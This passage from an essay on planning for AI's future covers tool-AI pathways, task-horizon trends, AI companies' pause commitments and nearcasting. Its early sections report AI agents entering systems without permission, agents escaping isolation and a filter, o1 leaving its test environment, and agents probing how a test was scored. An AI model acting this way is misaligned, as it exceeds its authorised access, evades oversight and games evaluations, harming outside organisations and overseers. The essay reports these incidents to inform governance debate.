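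Agents also reached systems they had no permission to enter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the next month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

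These incidents happened during testing or training, before any customer was involved. A rule against selling agents would not have prevented them, so the chain needs a separate link for internal use. That link may be the hardest, because a developer that gave up agents internally would lose much of its capacity to build the next model, or even the next tool. By May 2026, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code.

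The incidents strengthen the argument for wanting tools and may make regulators more willing to act. But the companies responded by pausing some work and adding safeguards, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up agents.

The d/acc pathway has had a mixed year too. Developers have kept releasing capable open-weight models, but Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could leave a decentralised system dependent on one very large supplier.

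*Plan A*, by the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, describes a desired future in another way. Astral Codex Ten calls it a "wish list" and a road map that sets out the best course its authors can find and what would follow from it. It starts from a timeline like the one in *AI 2027*, with coding agents already widespread. A planner beginning in late 2026 must also assume they are widespread, because the tool pathway now requires companies to withdraw products that people use every day.

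### Objections to tool AI

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that engineers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wanting it to be one. Training rewards whatever gets results, including unnoticed cheating, and more effective systems tend to behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument fairly well, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

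The objection is strong against a general-purpose assistant that companies train to complete long tasks, but much weaker against a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot send an email or log in to a server. The tool pathway therefore depends on how many of AGI's benefits can come from narrow systems. They might speed up drug discovery a great deal but do little for a small business that wants an AI to run its accounts.

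Public support is also uncertain. According to the tool scenario, nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a future of this kind, at least in the near term. Denkenberger pointed out that banning agents had received one vote out of 39 in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, and little support in another on LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI and rationality. He added that his question implied a permanent ban. The Foresight Institute replied that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution that would let people develop AGI later, when they were better prepared.

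The reply resolves much of the apparent contradiction. People can also prefer a world of tools while opposing a ban as a way to get there. But if tool AI is an interim arrangement, somebody has to decide when it ends. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a profitable product would want to know whether the restriction will last three years or thirty, and who can extend it.

The two pathways share some steps, and Erkers has discussed combining them, but they may also conflict. A model that helps design vaccines would fit both, since it is a tool that several laboratories could use for defence. But someone with an open-weight model can turn it into a simple agent by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. The tool pathway seems to need an authority that can stop this, and the way the d/acc pathway spreads technology would make that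 much harder. People who want both would have to decide which models are safe to release openly.

### Putting forecasts on milestones

The institute turned important milestones from both scenarios into questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and offered $5,000 for the eight people who made the best comments. The competition ended in November 2025, but people can keep forecasting until 2030. The questions supply the probabilities that most backcasts lack and give people a reason to check the scenarios before 2035.

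A forecast for a milestone doesn't show whether reaching it would help. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that a strict liability law passes by 2028 and a 20% chance that major developers limit agents by 2030. They might put the chance of limits at 50% if the law passes and 7% if it doesn't, which averages out at about 20%. Or they might think the chance is 20% either way. The published forecasts would be identical, but a campaigner for limits should care a lot about the law in the first case and very little in the second.

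Metaculus could ask forecasters to estimate both conditional probabilities. Even if the two differed greatly, the law might cause only part of the difference, because a country that passes such a law may already distrust agents.

The visible follow-up to AI Pathways has been discussion, mainly forecasts, comments and podcast interviews. The institute suggests how policymakers, researchers and funders could use the scenarios, but it does not give any of them a specific step to carry out. No government or AI company appears to have changed a law, budget or product because of the scenarios.

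### The Millennium Project's forty rules

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* also looks ahead to 2035, but the project, an international network of futures researchers, worked in a different order. It began with the problems, collecting the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions. It then asked 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries to assess 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global governance. Five authors then wrote one scenario each. The scenarios range from failure to success and are still in peer review.

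These are explorative scenarios about the transition to AGI, not backcasts. The tool pathway, by contrast, is an attempt to get many of AGI's benefits without building it.

With both a list of rules and a range of scenarios, a government can test how each rule would fare in each scenario. A licensing rule for AGI developers, for example, may work well if the United States and China both enforce it, and fail if either refuses. With 40 rules and five scenarios there are 200 such combinations to check, and a government could look for the rules that help in most scenarios. Petrini and Erkers's pathways give a better idea of what life might be like if things go well, but they are less useful for working out which laws would still be worth having if things go badly.

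The assessments don't put the rules in sequence or specify who should act first, so turning the study's favoured rules into a plan would require something like a backcast. The study is better connected to people in public life than AI Pathways is. The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a group of former presidents of the assembly, asked Jerome Glenn, who helped write the scenarios, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel could advise governments but could not adopt any of the forty rules itself.

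## AI companies' pause commitments: when pace and planner change

The town that wants to give up gas can set a deadline for its last new boiler because boilers will wear out at about the same rate in 2029 as they do now, and because there will still be a council. Planners who work on energy, food or water usually assume that the world will change slowly enough to put dates on steps, and that the planner will stay in place and keep the goal. The Dutch food studies had already shown that the second assumption can fail, when a ministry lost interest and a meat company bought the most active business partner. With AI, planners also can't be sure that change will be slow enough to date the steps.

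### How fast task horizons grow

A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is unrelated to the three horizons. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three growth rates for software tasks, depending on where the trend starts.

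| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These figures are less certain than they look. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR adopted a new set of tasks and made some changes to how it ran the tests, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. If horizons double every four months, going from 5 hours to 66 would take about 15 months.

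The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where they needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

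People who follow AI progress closely have been surprised in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made a month earlier about AI's software engineering skills already felt much too conservative. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right, since a model can improve quickly at work that a computer can check and slowly at everything else.

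### Forty-five doublings

The Hungarian panel put its first two steps in 2025 and 2040. Those 15 years would allow for 45 doublings if each took four months, or about 26 if each took seven.

Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours. After 26 doublings, a model could do a task that would take one person about 400,000 working years. After 45, it could do one that would take about 210 billion working years, or nearly sixty years for the world's entire present workforce. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because growth would slow, or task length would stop being a meaningful measure, long before then. But two reasonable readings of the same chart differ by a factor of more than half a million, so nobody can use it to decide what a step in 2040 should be.

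The same trends are more useful over short periods. After one year, the 12-hour horizon would grow to about 39 hours at the slower rate, or one week's work, and to 96 hours at the faster rate, or about two and a half weeks' work. A company could prepare for both. After two years, the two projected horizons would differ by a factor of six, and a planner would need a separate plan for each.

### Slow institutions and divided forecasters

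*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, implies that this calculation measures the wrong thing. It argues that AI's abilities in the laboratory matter less than how quickly people and organisations change their work to use it, which took decades with electricity. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to be careful, and they learn partly by waiting to see what goes wrong. The slow spread of AI among ordinary American firms fits this view better than AI companies' coding figures do.

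If they are right, a backcaster can still assign dates to many steps. Training judges to handle cases about AI agents might take ten years however good the agents become. The argument is weaker inside the AI companies, which can put a new model to work the day they finish training it. It is weaker still if they use the model to build the next one, since the technology could change a lot while other institutions are still adopting the previous version.

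Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more years than many plans cover. In July 2026, people on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the median expert's date for AGI at 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100. Some of this gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outdo nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But many well-informed people will think a planner who chooses either date is badly mistaken.

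### A pledge without a date

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, avoided the problem of dates by setting conditions instead. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, which gave Anthropic a proper decision point.

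GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the pledge through three revisions up to version 2.2, during which Anthropic adjusted the details. In May 2025, the month it first switched on the stricter safeguards, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop. It said that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that a few employees being able to steal one did not change the risk much.

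On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. In its account of the change, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons:

- Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant that Anthropic could no longer show the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results.
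- The American government had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

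*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Competition is the best of Anthropic's reasons, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company already had larger rivals. A pledge to stop is mainly useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before testing it. Uncertainty about thresholds is a good reason to act early, as Anthropic says it did with its biology safeguards, rather than to drop the pledge to pause. If the strictest safeguards are impossible, the original policy was to wait.

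### The conditions that replaced it

The new policy still obliges Anthropic to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the overall pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it must match those safeguards, and delay if necessary.

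If Anthropic and a rival are both a few months from such a model and the rival has poor safeguards, neither duty applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. This may well be the most likely case. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

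It is hard to tell whether the threshold has been met. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study suggested in November that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That could meet the threshold, but Anthropic had specified in July that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. An outsider can't tell from the redacted study whether progress has sped up or AI has only kept it steady, and the policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

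Anthropic can also change the policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It has published nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Several of the changes strengthened outside checks, such as by letting the trust request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. But a planner who wants to rely on a commitment for ten years needs more protection than being told of a change on the day it takes effect.

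### OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that was preparing its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

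In late September OpenAI went further and said it would pause the remaining training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this to the agent that had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but did not name anyone outside the company who would have to agree. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

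These were real interruptions by a company spending billions of dollars a month. But an incident is a poor trigger to plan around, because it works only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from.

On 12 September, between OpenAI's pauses, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, less than seven months after his company gave up its promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

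Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed to accept evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could tell the public that a company had abandoned a safeguard, which would be an improvement, but these provisions do not let the auditor stop a training run.

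### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company separately stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public.

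Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, and to give people time to study each new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend it.

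Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but finds these measures far too small. He estimated their effect using a model of AI progress from his group, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. He estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime. Keeping to a 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, but even if they were far off, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks.

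Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow down to 85. Others object from the opposite side. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur, who says that Amodei takes great care to align AI but ignores the need to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects that if only rich companies can follow the rules, the rules will protect them from competition.

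Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would like an extra year or two, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could therefore use up its entire lead and get only the lower end of what he wants. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from slowing it down, which he hopes export controls will help to do. Lifland would put the agreement first, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer is serious.

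The table compares the commitments by what sets them off and who can end them.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who can change or end it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 | Safeguards not ready for a more capable model | Anthropic's board | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies |
| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | A clear lead, or careful competitors | Anthropic's board | Kept developing |
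| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Incidents involving its agents | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some work in August; Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in the provisions described above | Each company, in practice | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | None, but a review in January | Anthropic | Google had just released four Gemini 4 models |

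In every row, the company that makes the commitment can also end it. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge without having used it and then delayed a model without one, which suggests that a pledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pause. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. This is weak evidence against the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone, because six weeks is a short delay and investors may have had other reasons to buy.

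Anthropic must decide in January 2027 whether to start training or extend the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development that month.

### Triggers in place of dates

If a plan's dates may be wrong, planners can replace them with triggers. For example, a government could require independent experts to oversee AI research before any company lets AI run research on its own, instead of aiming for that oversight by 2040.

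A trigger has to leave time to respond. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete a month's work, about 160 hours, and the necessary safeguard takes a year to build. If horizons double every four months, work on the safeguard must start when they reach 20 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until they reach about 49 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 hours to 66, contains both figures, so planners could disagree about whether work should already have started. Anthropic had the same problem with its biology thresholds.

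Planners can reduce the problem by setting triggers early and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. They can also base triggers on things that are easier to observe than capability, such as whether a company lets AI start training runs without a person's approval. Someone other than the company should decide whether a trigger has been met. Otherwise, a company that finds the trigger inconvenient can rewrite it, as happened in February.

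### Adaptive pathways

Water managers have a more developed version of this idea. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they illustrated with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it will stop being good enough. A dyke that can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise, for instance, would last a century if the sea rose 5 mm a year, and fifty years if it rose twice as fast. Planners then draw a map, like a metro map, of the measures they could switch to at that point, and watch for signs that a switch is coming. When a forecast changes, they revise the expected dates of the switches and keep the same map.

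The method also shows which early choices would close off later ones, as when The Natural Step's planners ask whether an investment is a flexible platform. It could suit AI reasonably well. For example, human review of AI-written code works until reviewers can no longer keep up. A company could decide now whether, at that point, it would slow the AI down, have other AI systems check the code, or use code no human has read only in systems where faults do little harm. Each option needs preparation, and a company that waited for a backlog of unreviewed code would have to choose in a hurry.

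But the Dutch plan does not affect how fast the sea rises, whereas an AI company helps create the risks it plans for and must also answer to investors. Dutch water planners can also count on public bodies that will be responsible for the delta for decades, and nobody has comparable responsibility for the pace of AI. Haasnoot's method therefore helps much more with a changing pace than with a changing planner.

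### Adjusting the plan without losing the goal

Adaptive management means taking a measure, watching what it does and correcting it. In *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management*, Van der Voorn (2023) combines it with backcasting and applies the combined method to a coastal region of South Africa. He argues that small corrections alone have proved insufficient, and sometimes harmful, in dealing with extreme weather. A sea wall may protect a town for a while but encourage more families to move in behind it, so that more people are at risk when the sea floods over it. Backcasting gives planners a direction, so they can judge whether their corrections are moving them towards the future they want.

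Anthropic's 14-day wait looks like adaptive management, since the company calls it an experiment, and Lifland sees some value in the practice. To learn from it, Anthropic would need to say beforehand what it expects to find in those 14 days and what result would persuade it to wait 60 days. It would also need a goal that a longer wait serves, because "slower than now" is a direction that doesn't specify when to stop slowing down.

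Dated goals can still work over short periods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that was at least as good at finding weaknesses in the company's biological and chemical safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October. This was an easier test than most backcasts face, because Anthropic chose the goal, controlled the work and judged the result. But ten months is short enough for trends in AI to still be some guide.

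Some strategists would abandon long plans altogether. *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), Stefan Michel's article for the Swiss business school IMD, lists 24 technologies that affect AI and gives 16,777,239 as the number of possible combinations, a figure Michel got from ChatGPT. (The correct number of combinations of two or more is 16,777,191.) He concludes that companies should give up scenarios and keep learning instead. Any 24 things have as many combinations, so the same argument would rule out scenarios for any subject with that many factors. Learning is good advice for a company that wants to survive, but it doesn't help a society decide what to aim for.

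### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed another answer, which he called nearcasting. Nearcasting means assuming that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asking what people should do. Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that was close to building such a system, and worked through how it might make the system safe with the methods then available.

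A nearcast's actors already exist, and it does not have to project a trend across 15 years. A nearcast made in December 2026 might assume that one company will be able to automate its AI research by the end of 2027. The company's managers or board could stop it from doing so. An auditor appointed under the White House accord could object, but the managers would not have to listen. Anthropic's waiting period would give its staff two weeks. The nearcast reveals a missing step, in which Congress gives a public body the power to extend the wait. That body would have to be hiring within months. Amodei and Lifland, who disagree about much else, both want the government to be able to block dangerous training.

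Nearcasts go out of date quickly. A nearcast written in January 2026 would probably have relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped by the end of February. Karnofsky himself, by then at Anthropic, argued for removing it. But a short nearcast takes little work to rewrite, and planners who rewrote it every few months would have to notice when a commitment they depend on had changed.

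A nearcast is also a poor guide if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because the world will then have changed a great deal before AI transforms it. And a nearcast doesn't include a desired future, so Magma's managers might get through a dangerous year safely without knowing what sort of society they were trying to reach, or whether anybody else wanted it.
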